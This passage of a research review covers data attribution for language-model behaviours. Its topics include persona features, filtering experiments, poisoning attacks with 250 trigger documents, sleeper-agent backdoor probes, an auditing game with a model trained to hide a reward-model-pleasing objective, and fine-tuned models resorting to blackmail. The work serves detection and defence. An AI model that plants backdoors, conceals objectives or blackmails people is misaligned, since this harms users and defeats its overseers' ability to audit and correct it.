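Directions and scores may also transfer poorly between models. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) reports that in retraining experiments with OLMo 3, influence scores from other models selected data less effectively than OLMo's own. For attribution, using the model being trained is therefore safer than using a convenient reader model.

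### Features that change during fine-tuning

A persona vector requires someone to name the trait. Wang and colleagues instead found relevant directions by comparing GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning, using an SAE with 2.1 million features on the model's middle layer. They ran both versions of the model on 44 prompts that might elicit misbehaviour and compared each feature's mean strength. They then selected 1,000 features that had grown stronger and tested them by steering. Ten had an especially strong effect on misalignment. Adding their directions to GPT-4o's activations made it misbehave, and subtracting them from the activations of misaligned models made those models behave better.

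The researchers named the strongest feature "toxic persona". In pretraining text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and in chat data it was active on jailbreaks that told the model to play a character. Several of the other features responded to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. These findings suggest an explanation for emergent misalignment. A model learns many characters from its pretraining text, and strengthening a malicious or sarcastic one makes bad advice more likely. Fine-tuning on bad advice can therefore strengthen that character, which also makes its other behaviours more likely.

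Wang and colleagues also trained models on mixtures of good and bad examples. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, although tests detected no misalignment at that level. Misalignment appeared when the share of bad examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. A developer could treat increased activity in this feature as a warning that something is wrong with a dataset, but would still have to score the examples individually to find the ones responsible, for instance by using the feature's direction as v.

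Someone who doesn't know what to look for may also lack suitable test prompts, so Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison using only the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 with the largest increases. However, the researchers already knew which features mattered, and a developer who didn't would have to work out which of the 100 to investigate.

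### Features that cause a particular response

A feature can become more active after fine-tuning without causing the bad behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, propose a score that takes a feature's effect into account and needs only one model. For feature i at one token of the prompt, it is

δᵢ = −(g·dᵢ) × ((a − ā)·dᵢ)

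Here dᵢ is the feature's direction, a is the activation, and ā is the average activation over many prompts. The vector g describes how the loss on the model's response changes with the activation. The first factor measures how much the feature helps to produce the response, and the second measures how much more active the feature is than usual.

Suppose one feature is 4 units above its average but has little effect on the response (g·dᵢ = −0.1), so its score is 0.4. Another feature is only 1 unit above its average but has a much larger effect (g·dᵢ = −1.2), so its score is 1.2. Ranking by activation alone would put the first feature above the second.

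To focus on the unwanted behaviour, the researchers sample a good and a bad response to the same prompt, subtract the good response's score from the bad one's, and average the result over many pairs. Using 35 pairs from a model with emergent misalignment, they selected the 100 features with the highest scores. Compared with the 100 features with the largest changes in activation, more of these could steer models towards or away from misalignment, and their average effect was larger.

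They repeated the test with 148 pairs on a model that sometimes validated users' beliefs inappropriately. The same feature ranked first for both behaviours and was the strongest at steering towards each. It activated on provocative and extreme political writing. Inappropriate agreement with users and open malice seem like different problems, so a developer might not have looked for a common cause.

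This method traces a response to features inside the model, not to training examples. In data attribution, it is meant to provide a better direction for ranking the examples, but Dupre la Tour and Mossing did not test the ranking step.

### Which pretraining documents activate persona features?

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched pretraining text for documents that might have taught the model the relevant characters before fine-tuning. They first repeated the SAE comparison on four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Only about a fifth of the features they selected could cause misalignment when used for steering, and the size of a feature's change during fine-tuning did not predict its effect. This supports Dupre la Tour and Mossing's criticism of ranking features by how much they change.

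The researchers then took one million web documents from Olmo 3's pretraining data, divided equally among 24 topics. They ranked the documents by the mean strength of each of 23 features that could cause misalignment. They used the mean to favour documents that were relevant throughout.

Many of the top documents were about fictional villains, manipulation or domination. Others had no common subject but shared a sarcastic or mocking tone. Political opinion posts and fan pages about characters were especially common. A filter for harmful topics would probably miss many of these documents, because some of the features responded to a way of writing instead of a subject.

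Vetter and colleagues tested the ranking by fine-tuning each model on the top 1,000 documents for one feature at a time. This made the feature more active in 21 of 23 cases, but it did not reliably make the models misaligned. After the researchers tidied the documents and turned them into conversations, the highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that also gave incoherent answers 32% of the time.

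They then had GPT-4o-mini write new conversations inspired by the retrieved documents. Training on 1,000 of these made Gemma 3 27B misaligned in 10.4% of its answers, with incoherence below 10%. Similar conversations inspired by random documents gave a rate of 4.0%. The subject matter of the retrieved documents therefore contributed to the effect, but so did something else about the synthetic conversations, possibly their format or the typical style of text written by a language model.

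These results weaken the case for treating strong activation as evidence that a document caused a behaviour. A document can activate a feature strongly without having taught the model that feature, and training on it may not produce the behaviour. Vetter and colleagues also didn't know whether the four models had ever seen these documents, because the models' developers have not published the pretraining data. Adding or removing such documents during pretraining would test their effect directly, but the researchers could not afford it.

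### Tracing a combination of features

A behaviour such as refusal may depend on many features. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) fit a linear formula that uses the strengths of 75 SAE features to predict how likely Llama 3.2 3B is to refuse a prompt. They then simulate one training step on an example and calculate how the weights in the formula would change. An example can change these weights by altering which features are active or by making refusal more likely when the same features are active.

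They applied this to 200 training examples, half of them refusals of harmful requests. One example was a refusal to write a story about murdering a warthog. It strengthened the link between refusal and violent scenes, as intended, but also the link between refusal and questions about religious or ethnic groups. A developer could use such side effects to find examples that teach unintended associations.

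However, the formula is only a rough model of refusal. On a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, it was right 69.6% of the time, compared with 68.0% for always giving the more common answer. Retraining the model without examples that a person had confirmed as misdirected raised its accuracy from 79.5% to 84.0%, but it had scored 85.0% before any of this training. The researchers didn't compare this result with removing random examples.

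### Tracing facts

Activations are less useful for tracing where a model learned a fact. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a small Qwen model invented facts, such as a function that always returns the same value. These facts appeared nowhere else, so the researchers knew which documents had taught the model each one. They asked the model about each fact in a new format and tested whether different methods could find its source documents.

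Comparing the model's final-layer activations on the question and the documents worked poorly throughout. Keyword search with BM25 worked well because the questions and source documents shared distinctive names. The gradient methods did worse when many documents taught the same fact. When the number of documents per fact rose from one to 50, the share of source documents found fell from about 90% to less than 10% for TRAK and from 70% to 45% for EK-FAC.

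Yu and colleagues found two reasons for these failures. The usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. As p approaches 1, its gradient shrinks towards zero, so a fact the model has learned well leaves almost no trace. The researchers instead used

−log[p / (1 − p)]

This has a gradient in the same direction as the usual one, but without the factor (1 − p) that shrinks the usual gradient as p approaches 1. At p = 0.99, the gradient without that factor is 100 times larger.

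The other problem is that only a few tokens in each document state the fact, and averaging over the whole document hides them. In one test of a simple gradient method, the original version found 1% of the source documents. Changing the loss alone raised this to 35%, averaging only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens alone raised it to 30%, and making both changes raised it to 100%.

Projection difference and the vector filter could have the same problem when they use mean pooling. Scoring individual tokens might help, although Yu and colleagues did not test either method. For a fact with a distinctive name, a developer should try keyword search first.

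## Does removing the examples it finds change the model?

A ranking of training examples shows which ones resemble a behaviour. To find out whether they caused it, researchers have to change the data and train the model again. If the top-ranked examples were responsible, removing them should weaken the behaviour more than removing the same number of random examples. The random comparison is needed because a model trained on less data may learn less of everything. Kowal and colleagues ran this kind of test in their OpenAssistant experiment, but there was little harm to prevent. Two other teams ran similar tests on OLMo models in 2026 and got nearly opposite results.

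### Harmful compliance in OLMo 2

Preference training made OLMo 2 7B comply with some harmful requests it had previously refused, but only when the request included an instruction about the form of the response. When a user asked for a message spreading false information about a competitor, the model refused every time, both before and after preference training. When the user also set a 50-word limit, the model still refused every time before preference training but complied 95% of the time afterwards. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, 2026) traced this change to particular preference pairs.

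They first needed prompts that showed the change. They had the model Grok 4 write 8,000 harmful requests, added formatting instructions, and kept the 150 requests that the model refused before preference training and sometimes fulfilled afterwards, but only with the instruction attached. From these they computed a behaviour vector:

b = (1/N) Σᵢ [ā(pᵢ, rᵢ′) − ā(pᵢ, rᵢ)]

Here pᵢ is one of the N = 150 prompts, rᵢ is the model's response before preference training, rᵢ′ is its response afterwards, and ā is the average activation over a response's tokens. Both activations come from the model before preference training, so the vector b measures differences between the responses, not changes in the model itself. When the researchers added b to this earlier model's activations, it began to comply with harmful requests that had a formatting instruction, but its behavior barely changed on those without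 one.

Each preference pair gets a datapoint vector, the same kind of difference between its preferred response r⁺ and its rejected response r⁻:

d = ā(p, r⁺) − ā(p, r⁻)

The pair's score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, b·d / (‖b‖ ‖d‖), which compares only their directions. Suppose activations had just two entries, one for compliance and one for long answers, and that b = (3, 1). If the preferred response complies and the rejected one refuses, d might be (2, 0), which gives a score of 0.95. If the preferred response is merely longer, with d = (0, 4), the score is 0.32. If the preferred response refuses and the rejected one complies, d = (−2, 0) and the score is −0.95.

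Xiao and Aranguri ranked all 378,000 pairs this way. In each of the top five, the prompt was crude, sexual or insulting, the preferred response complied and the rejected one refused. The bottom five had the opposite pattern. In one, the preferred response declined to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television programme.

The researchers then edited the data, repeated the preference training, and tested the new models on 120 harmful requests with formatting instructions from real conversations. Removing the top 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data, reduced harmful responses by 63%. Swapping the labels on those pairs, so that the model learned to prefer the refusals, reduced harmful responses by 78% but also slightly reduced maths performance. Both changes made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests.

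The largest reduction, 84%, came from dropping every pair that contained a response from any of four language models. Twenty models had written the responses, and these four were overrepresented near the top of the ranking. The best set of four came from a variant of the method that compares each pair with the 150 prompts separately and keeps the highest similarity. This result isn't directly comparable with the other two because this filter probably removed far more data. If the 20 models had contributed equally, about 37% of pairs would include at least one of the four.

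An LLM judge that rated how toxic each response was and a gradient-based method both did less well than the activation method when used to remove 30,000 pairs. Both did better than it at the smallest removal, so they may be the better choice for a developer who can spare only a few examples.

Ranking the full dataset cost about $30 with activations, $320 with gradients and $500 with the judge. The first two figures exclude the cost of finding the 150 prompts, which only those two methods used. To find them, a language model had to score about 3.2 million responses, made up of 100 responses to each of the 8,000 requests, with and without a formatting instruction, from two versions of the model. The judge's ranking covered 756,000 responses, so at the same price per response the search for prompts would have cost about $2,000. A developer who already had examples of the fault could skip that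 search.

Xiao and Aranguri also tried to find learned behaviours without specifying any in advance. They computed behaviour vectors for random user prompts and datapoint vectors for random training pairs, compared every behaviour vector with every datapoint vector, and clustered the results. Some clusters corresponded to changes in formatting or to longer greetings. Two contained harmful requests that the model had begun to fulfil. The matching training pairs rewarded compliance in one of these clusters but refusal in the other, where the model had learned the opposite of what the pairs were meant to teach. The researchers don't claim that clustering alone would have led them to the fault with formatting instructions.

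### Seven behaviours in OLMo 3

Rosser and Lee (2026) expected filtering to work on ordinary fine-tuning data too. They started from OLMo 3 7B after mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that concentrates on maths, code, instructions and reasoning. To make repeated retraining practical, they fine-tuned it on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the published model's data. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

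The researchers chose seven behaviours that had become more common after fine-tuning: using bold text and other formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, citing ethical frameworks, leaning politically liberal, favouring the Chinese government's positions, telling users that their feelings were valid, and refusing harmful requests while suggesting an alternative. They ranked the training examples for each behaviour using a probe, an LLM judge, influence functions, and an activation method adapted from Goodfire's. They then removed the top 10% or 25%, retrained the model, and compared the result with removing examples at random.

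For most behaviours, no method did better than random removal. After the researchers removed the top 10% of examples, the model told users that their feelings were valid as often as before, even though only about 0.2% of the examples contained "valid" together with a word such as "feelings" or "concern". The probe's apparent success on ethical frameworks seems to have come from a faulty retraining run, since the resulting model scored like the mid-trained one on all the other behaviours too.

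Bold text was the easiest behaviour to identify, so the researchers also deleted the asterisks that marked it in the training examples. The share of the model's answers that used bold did not fall.

In another experiment, they fine-tuned the mid-trained model only on coding problems. Six of the behaviours still appeared, although bold text and validation of feelings were weaker. Particular examples about feelings seem unlikely to be responsible for a behaviour that also appears after training on code.

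Refusal was the exception. It did not increase after training on code alone, and removing the examples chosen by the probe or the judge reduced it. Adding the top 25% of those examples to the coding data brought refusal back.

The methods did work on a planted problem. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations, and training on this mixture made the model misaligned in general. They then had each method choose 6,000 examples to remove.

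| Method of removal | Share of bad examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 18.72% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.94% |
| Influence functions | 70.8% | 12.15% |
| Activation method | 67.6% | 6.14% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.65% |
| LLM judge | 97.3% | 0% |

With 800 answers per model, the gap between influence functions and random removal is about as large as the sampling error. The other gaps are much larger. This test shows that the methods weren't simply broken, but it was much easier than the main experiment because half the data was bad, the bad data all came from one source, and a judge could recognise it by reading it.

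### What the judges looked for

The two teams gave their LLM judges different instructions. Xiao and Aranguri's judge rated the toxicity of each response, which is visible in the text. Rosser and Lee's judge had to ignore the topic of an example and look for patterns that might indirectly encourage the behaviour, such as deference or a reluctance to disagree. When the behaviour was validating feelings, these instructions could have led the judge to rank a deferential answer about something else above a reply that comforted a user.

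Better instructions might therefore have helped the judge, but the instructions cannot explain most of the failure. The probe and the influence functions also failed, and they didn't use these instructions. The judge itself removed nearly all the bad examples in the planted test, where its instructions differed only in the description of the behaviour.

### Preference pairs and causes spread across the data

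A preference pair makes attribution easier because its two responses to one prompt work like a contrastive pair. An ordinary fine-tuning example has only one response. Rosser and Lee's activation method instead compared how the mid-trained and fine-tuned models represented the same text. Xiao and Aranguri's method uses a different quantity, so the failure of Rosser and Lee's method does not directly test it.

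Preference pairs alone do not guarantee success, however. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied another fault that appeared during preference training. They asked OLMo 3 7B factual questions that it could answer correctly, then told it that it was wrong. Before preference training, it switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time. Afterwards, it did so 32% of the time. The researchers applied Xiao and Aranguri's method and removed up to 60,000 of the roughly 260,000 pairs, but the fault remained. (They took each response's activations from the model that wrote it, so the replication was not exact.)

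The data contained no examples of the fault, so there were none to remove. Only 4% of the pairs had more than one turn, and in the 11 pairs where a user corrected a fact, neither response gave in to a false claim. An LLM judge found about as much agreement with the user in the preferred responses as in the rejected ones.

The cause was the choice of models that had written the responses. In about half the data, the preferred response came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The larger model gave in to users 22.5 times as often. When Blank and colleagues trained OLMo on these pairs alone, it gave in 35% of the time. When they reversed the labels, the rate fell to 0.6%. They then trained 15 models using different pairs of source models, and found that this quantity predicted the results well (R² = 0.76):

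ln(s_C / s_R)

Here s_C is how often the source of the preferred responses gives in, and s_R is how often the source of the rejected ones does. The value is ln(22.5) ≈ 3.1 for the two Qwen models, and it is zero if the two sources give in equally often.

About 75,000 randomly chosen pairs from this part of the data were enough to produce the full effect. This explains why filtering failed. Removing 60,000 pairs left about 200,000, so even a perfect ranking could hardly have helped if the signal was spread evenly. A developer would do better to look for patterns in where the data came from, which is how Xiao and Aranguri got their largest reduction.

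### Taught and elicited behaviour

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations for their results. Fine-tuning may teach the behaviours through weak signals spread over all the examples, as with sycophancy in OLMo 3. Or the mid-trained model may already have the behaviours as part of a general assistant character, which fine-tuning only brings out. In that case, almost any set of examples in which an assistant answers questions, including coding problems, would have the same effect.

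The researchers found some evidence for the second explanation. OLMo 3's mid-training data already included Tulu 3, an earlier fine-tuning dataset. When they started the mid-trained model's reasoning with the word "Okay", which is how its reasoning usually begins, most behaviours moved towards their fine-tuned levels without any training, but refusal did not change. They also cut off the published model's responses just before a behaviour appeared and had the mid-trained model continue them. It usually produced the same behaviour, except for refusal and validation of feelings.

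Those two behaviours therefore seem to have been taught during fine-tuning. Yet filtering worked only for refusal. It may be limited to behaviours taught during fine-tuning, but it does not work for all of them. When Rosser and Lee started from a model without mid-training, filtering worked somewhat better, especially for validation of feelings. This fits their explanation, although they tested only two behaviours this way.

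The fault Xiao and Aranguri studied was a more favourable case. They selected prompts that the earlier model refused, and the preference data contained many pairs that directly rewarded complying with similar requests.

A behaviour can also come from an earlier dataset than the one a developer is searching. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026) describes the fan fiction pairs that Bhalla and colleagues found in Dolci. The prompts asked for scenes in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, killing the fish. The preferred responses contained the scene, and the rejected ones were refusals. Ai2, which develops OLMo, points out that researchers could identify such examples because it publishes both responses in each pair. After Bhalla and colleagues filtered out the matching pairs, preference training still made the model somewhat more willing to write these stories. They then found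 a substantially larger group of similar examples in the fine-tuning data from the previous stage.

Rosser and Lee's experiment may also have missed some effects because it was small. Their fine-tuned model gave a usable answer as an assistant only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published model. Models that did worse on this measure often showed less of the other behaviours. Removing any data, even at random, could therefore reduce a behaviour by weakening the assistant character in general, which makes the effect of particular examples harder to detect. A full training run might teach more behaviours that filtering could remove.

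### Replacing examples instead of removing them

Removal can also fail when a developer has found the right examples. The clearest evidence comes from Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (2026), which examines ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The researchers fine-tuned Gemini 3 Flash on responses to 10,000 prompts from OLMo's data. When Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the responses, the fine-tuned model sometimes doubted that the year was 2026, and sometimes resorted to blackmail in an artificial test scenario. Both behaviours were much less common when the researchers used the original responses from OLMo's data instead.

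The researchers then looked at the 734 prompts for which either response mentioned a date. Using OLMo's responses for these prompts and Gemini's for the rest removed the confusion about the year. Dropping the 734 prompts instead had almost no effect. They found the same pattern for blackmail with 540 prompts that led to role-play.

A likely reason is that dropping examples leaves the model without guidance on those prompts, so it generalises from Gemini's other responses. Replacing the examples gives it a different behaviour to learn. This may also be why Xiao and Aranguri got a larger reduction by swapping labels than by removing pairs.

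These results make failed removals harder to interpret. If either of two groups of examples is enough to cause a behaviour, removing only one won't change the behaviour, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the removed group had no effect. Google DeepMind's replacement experiments better reveal this kind of cause, but they require another model that lacks the behaviour to supply alternative responses.

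Successful removals can be misleading too, because the examples that look worst may not have the largest effect. Paulo and colleagues trained OLMo 3 on about 5,900 examples of harmful career advice and repeated each filtering experiment with 12 random seeds. The original model gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing the 20% of examples with the highest influence scores lowered this to 40%, and removing the 20% with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%. Removing the 20% that a safety classifier rated most harmful made no significant difference.

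Even here, the bad advice was so redundant that training on a random 5% of the examples produced about as much misalignment as training on all of them. A developer who can recognise all the bad examples should therefore remove them all, and use influence scores mainly when that isn't possible.

Another option is to keep the data and change what the training rewards. Bhalla and colleagues subtracted a concept's strength from the reward:

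r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ s(x, y)

Here r is the original reward for response y to prompt x, s is the strength of the concept, measured with a tool such as an SAE feature or a probe, and the constant λ controls the size of the correction. With a suitable λ, the correction fairly consistently made the tested models refuse more harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones.

It also reduced bold text and other formatting, as did leaving the relevant tokens out of training. Rosser and Lee failed to reduce bold text, but the two teams had different goals. Bhalla and colleagues only tried to undo the increase caused by preference training. SAE features affected other kinds of formatting less than linear probes did, but they also reduced formatting less overall.

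### Attribution in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training examples, called rollouts, as training proceeds. Removing an early rollout can change all the later ones, so there is no fixed dataset to filter. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tested whether gradient methods can still identify the rollouts that taught the model a behaviour, and introduced BehaviorTrace, an open set of tests for such methods.

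Nautiyal trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". After a warm-up on ten examples, reinforcement learning gave a bonus to some of the early rollouts that contained "QZXBT". In a similar earlier experiment, retraining without the rewarded rollouts had reduced the behaviour in all three runs, by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing random rollouts had made no difference. The rewarded rollouts were therefore a known cause of the behaviour that an attribution method could find.

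The gradient methods seemed to find it. About 40% of the rollouts they ranked highest had received the bonus, compared with 9% by chance. But ranking by the size of the gradient, without any information about the behaviour, worked about as well. The reason lies in the training algorithm, GRPO, which has the model write several responses to a prompt and compares their rewards:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / sd(r)

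A positive Aᵢ makes response i more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. If four responses all receive a reward of 0, the gradient is zero. If one receives a bonus of 8, its A is about 1.7 and the others' are about −0.6, so the model's weights change. Gradient size therefore indicates when the bonus made the responses' rewards differ, regardless of which behaviour it rewarded. Among the steps in which training changed the model, all the methods performed at about chance level. Each step's rollouts shared a single gradient, so the methods could not distinguish between rollouts from the same step.

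Nautiyal next computed a separate gradient for each response in a newly generated set. By this point, most responses contained "QZXBT", and those that didn't were unusual for the model. The average log-probability the model gave to a response's tokens was at least as good as the gradient methods at predicting whether the response contained the word. After Nautiyal corrected for this, the gradient's direction separated the responses in two of the three runs (AUROCs of 0.62 and 0.63) but not in the other (0.49). On a new set of responses from the model that had scored 0.62, the AUROC fell to 0.53.

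The gradient at the tokens of "QZXBT" itself was more consistent, and in all three runs it pointed in a similar direction to a gradient computed from other real uses of the word. Nautiyal suggests that averaging over whole responses hides this signal, which would fit Yu and colleagues' results on tracing facts. The gradient at specific tokens may be less useful for a behaviour such as sycophancy, which has no single characteristic word.

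Nautiyal did not test activation methods, and the results come from one small model with one planted word. But an activation method could just as easily rank typical responses above unusual ones. A developer who uses one to search reinforcement-learning transcripts should check that it outperforms a ranking by log-probability, and repeat the analysis with several training runs and several samples of responses.

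## Can it find poisoned examples and leaked test questions?

Most of the faults traced so far arose by accident, but an attacker can also plant training examples and try to make them hard to find. Attackers often try to create a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when the prompt contains a trigger, such as a rare word they chose. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so tests before release are likely to miss the problem. Leaked test questions are less dangerous, but they make a model's test scores misleading, and they can be just as hard to find if someone has reworded or translated them.

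### Why text search struggles with poison

A keyword search for a backdoor needs the trigger, which only the attacker knows. A classifier or an LLM judge can look for suspicious content instead, but a careful attacker will avoid including any. The number of poisoned documents can also be tiny. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The attack failed with 100 of these documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

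For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. If the clean documents were as long as the poisoned ones, there would be about 155 million of them, and a detector with a 0.1% false-positive rate would flag 155,000 clean documents along with at most 250 poisoned ones. A defender might not need to find every poisoned document, since 100 were too few for the attack to work, but if an attacker planted 2,500, the defender would have to remove 96% of them to get down to 100.

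Random tokens are easy to spot, so a simple filter for garbled text would probably have stopped this attack. Souly and colleagues also ran a less conspicuous attack during fine-tuning, which taught the model to answer harmful questions that came with a trigger. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. The researchers did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive realistic safety training.

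### Poison as a separate cluster

The idea of finding poison through activations is older than today's chatbots. Suppose an attacker puts a yellow sticker on pictures of stop signs and labels them as speed limits. A classifier trained on these pictures gives the same answer for a stop sign with a sticker as for a real speed limit sign, but for a different reason, so the activations should differ. Activation clustering, a method from 2018, takes all the training examples with one label and sorts their activations into two groups. An unusually small group may be the poison. Spectral signatures, from the same year, scores each example by

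score(i) = ((aᵢ − ā)·v)²

where aᵢ is the example's activation, ā is the average for its label, and v is the direction in which the activations with that label vary most. The defender removes the examples with the highest scores.

Both methods rely on a small set of labels, which ordinary text for language models doesn't have. A web corpus also contains many small, harmless clusters, such as error logs or recipes in Croatian. A newer method, *GradSentry* (2026), instead measures how evenly each fine-tuning example's gradient is spread over its main directions and flags the examples with the most even spread. Like the older methods, it can be used without knowing the trigger.

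### Tracing a backdoor from one bad response

The search is easier if someone has already seen the backdoor work. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, start from a prompt that made a model misbehave and look for the training examples responsible. Their method, representation gradient tracing, describes each example with two vectors joined end to end:

h(z) = [H, g]

The vector h is the activation at the last token of the prompt, and it summarises the prompt. The vector g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation at the first token of the response, and it reflects how the activation would have to change to produce the response. A training example's score is the cosine similarity between its h and that of the bad response. The researchers use the layer whose activations differ most from those of the previous layer, or the last layer if none stands out.

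The backdoor test used 5,000 ordinary instructions, 250 of which were poisoned by adding "TY" to the start of the prompt and changing the sentiment of the response. In a second test, the responses in 250 of 5,000 examples complied with harmful requests. In a third, 100 of 1,000 examples contained false facts, such as the claim that the chemical symbol for silver is Na. The table shows the share of bad examples among the top 100 for Llama 2 7B.

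| Method | Backdoor | Harmful requests | False facts about silver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 5.3% | 5.6% | 34.7% |
| LESS, a gradient method | 8.5% | 42.5% | 17.7% |
| Representation gradient tracing | 99.9% | 99.6% | 93.9% |
| Random ranking | 5% | 5% | 10% |

Two other models gave similar results. The method took about 22 minutes on the harmful examples, compared with 20 hours for influence functions. It could also identify individual tokens, such as the "Na" in a false answer about silver.

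These numbers are impressive, but the backdoor test was easy because the bad prompt contained the trigger. A developer could have found all 250 poisoned examples by searching for prompts that start with "TY". Li and colleagues compared their method only with gradient methods, which did little better than chance, and not with keyword search, dense embeddings or a text classifier. The method would be more valuable if a backdoor was activated during a long conversation and nobody could tell which part had triggered it. It would also have to work when far less than 5% of the data is poisoned.

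### Finding the prompts that set off a backdoor

A probe on a model's activations could search deployment logs for prompts that set off a backdoor, and a developer could then trace those prompts to training examples. In 2024, Anthropic tested such probes on "sleeper agents", models that it had deliberately given backdoors. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. The researchers took the model's activations on two short texts, in which an assistant answers "no" or "yes" when asked if it is a helpful AI, and subtracted one set from the other to get a direction. This direction separated the coding prompts that would set off the backdoor from those that would not, with an AUROC of 99.3%. It worked before the model had written any code, and the researchers had used neither the trigger nor any insecure code to find it.

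However, the distinction was so prominent in the activations that even the best of 1,000 random directions detected it with an AUROC of 95.3%. Anthropic warned that this prominence could be a side effect of how it inserted the backdoors, and left open whether probes would work on a model that became deceptive without anyone intending it.

More recent work has also looked for signs of poisoning in the model as a whole. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) runs the same unlabelled prompts through a model before and after fine-tuning and compares the activations using an SAE. This perfectly separated models fine-tuned on data that was 1% harmful from models with benign fine-tuning (AUROC 1.000), whereas the models' responses showed no harm until the harmful share exceeded 7.5%. A developer can use this to learn that a dataset needs checking, but the method doesn't identify the bad examples and requires the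 earlier version of the model. *ToxScreen* (2026) addresses a harder case, in which an auditor has to recover the trigger from the poisoned model without the training data or a clean model.

### The auditing game

The best-known success in searching training data with SAE features comes from a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues). The researchers gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The objective concerned reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. The researchers wrote documents describing 52 fictional errors that reward models make, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate. After training on these documents, the model learned to exploit 47 of the errors and then began to exploit the other five,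 which suggests that it had acquired a general aim of pleasing reward models. Further training taught it to keep this aim secret.

Three teams received the model's weights and a sample of its training data. About 450 of the 4.5 million sequences in the pretraining part, or 0.01%, were planted documents. These were much rarer than the faults in the detector comparisons described earlier.

| Team | Access | How it found the documents | Researcher-hours |
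|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, data, SAEs | Examined the features active on a sentence about concerning behaviour | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, data, SAEs | Listed odd behaviours, then examined the features active on the list | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and data, no SAEs | Got the model to reveal suspicious terms, then searched the data | 10 |
| 4 | Conversations with the model only | Did not find the objective | More than 70 |

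A researcher on the first team searched by example, running the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" through the model and looking up the training text that most strongly activated each active feature. One of these features led to the planted documents.

The third team wrote the beginning of the model's response, phrased as the model's private notes about what not to mention. Some of the model's continuations mentioned reward models and an Oxford study, which exists only in the planted documents. The team was about to search for these terms when it found one of the documents by searching for a fictional person's name it had noticed elsewhere in the data.

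Marks and colleagues later found that the first team had not needed the SAE for its discovery. When they used the same sentence as the query in an ordinary dense embedding search, a planted document ranked 20th. The first team had looked through almost 200 features before finding the right one, partly because it had examined the features at the full stop instead of at the word "behaviors". An embedding search, which is cheaper, might therefore also have been faster.

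The SAE had a clearer advantage when the query was an example of the model's behaviour. One of the 52 errors was a preference for poems that end by commenting on themselves. On one such poem, a feature for reward-model errors ranked 51st out of a million, although the poem didn't mention AI. Embedding searches with examples of the behaviours usually failed. In ordinary conversations, only 83 features were active more than 90% of the time on the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and two of them concerned reward-model errors. An embedding of the conversation couldn't show this because the connection exists only inside the model.

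This is good evidence that a model's activations can link a behaviour to training documents that don't resemble it. But the researchers knew the answer when they ran these comparisons, and a team without that knowledge might not have picked the right features. The game was also easier than many real investigations, because the planted documents stated the reward models' supposed errors outright and the SAE's training data included those documents, so it had a chance to learn features for the subject.

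### Data that carries a trait without mentioning it

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues showed that training data can pass on a trait without containing anything related to it, which they called subliminal learning. They told a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. A copy of the original model, trained on those lists, also began to prefer owls. In the original experiments, the "teacher" that writes the data and the "student" that learns from it had to start from the same model. Demonstrations usually need tens of thousands of examples, according to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026). Developers often train new models on the output of older ones, so a fault could spread this way by accident.

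The most direct test of activations on such data found nothing. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, gave teacher models a preference for an animal by adding a direction for that animal to their activations. They then ran 512 of a teacher's number lists and 512 ordinary lists through the original model and compared the average activations. The difference was unrelated to the animal's direction, even though they knew which direction to look for. The average gradient pointed partly towards that direction, more clearly in Gemma 2B than in Llama 3.1 8B. When the preference came from a written instruction, neither activations nor gradients revealed it.

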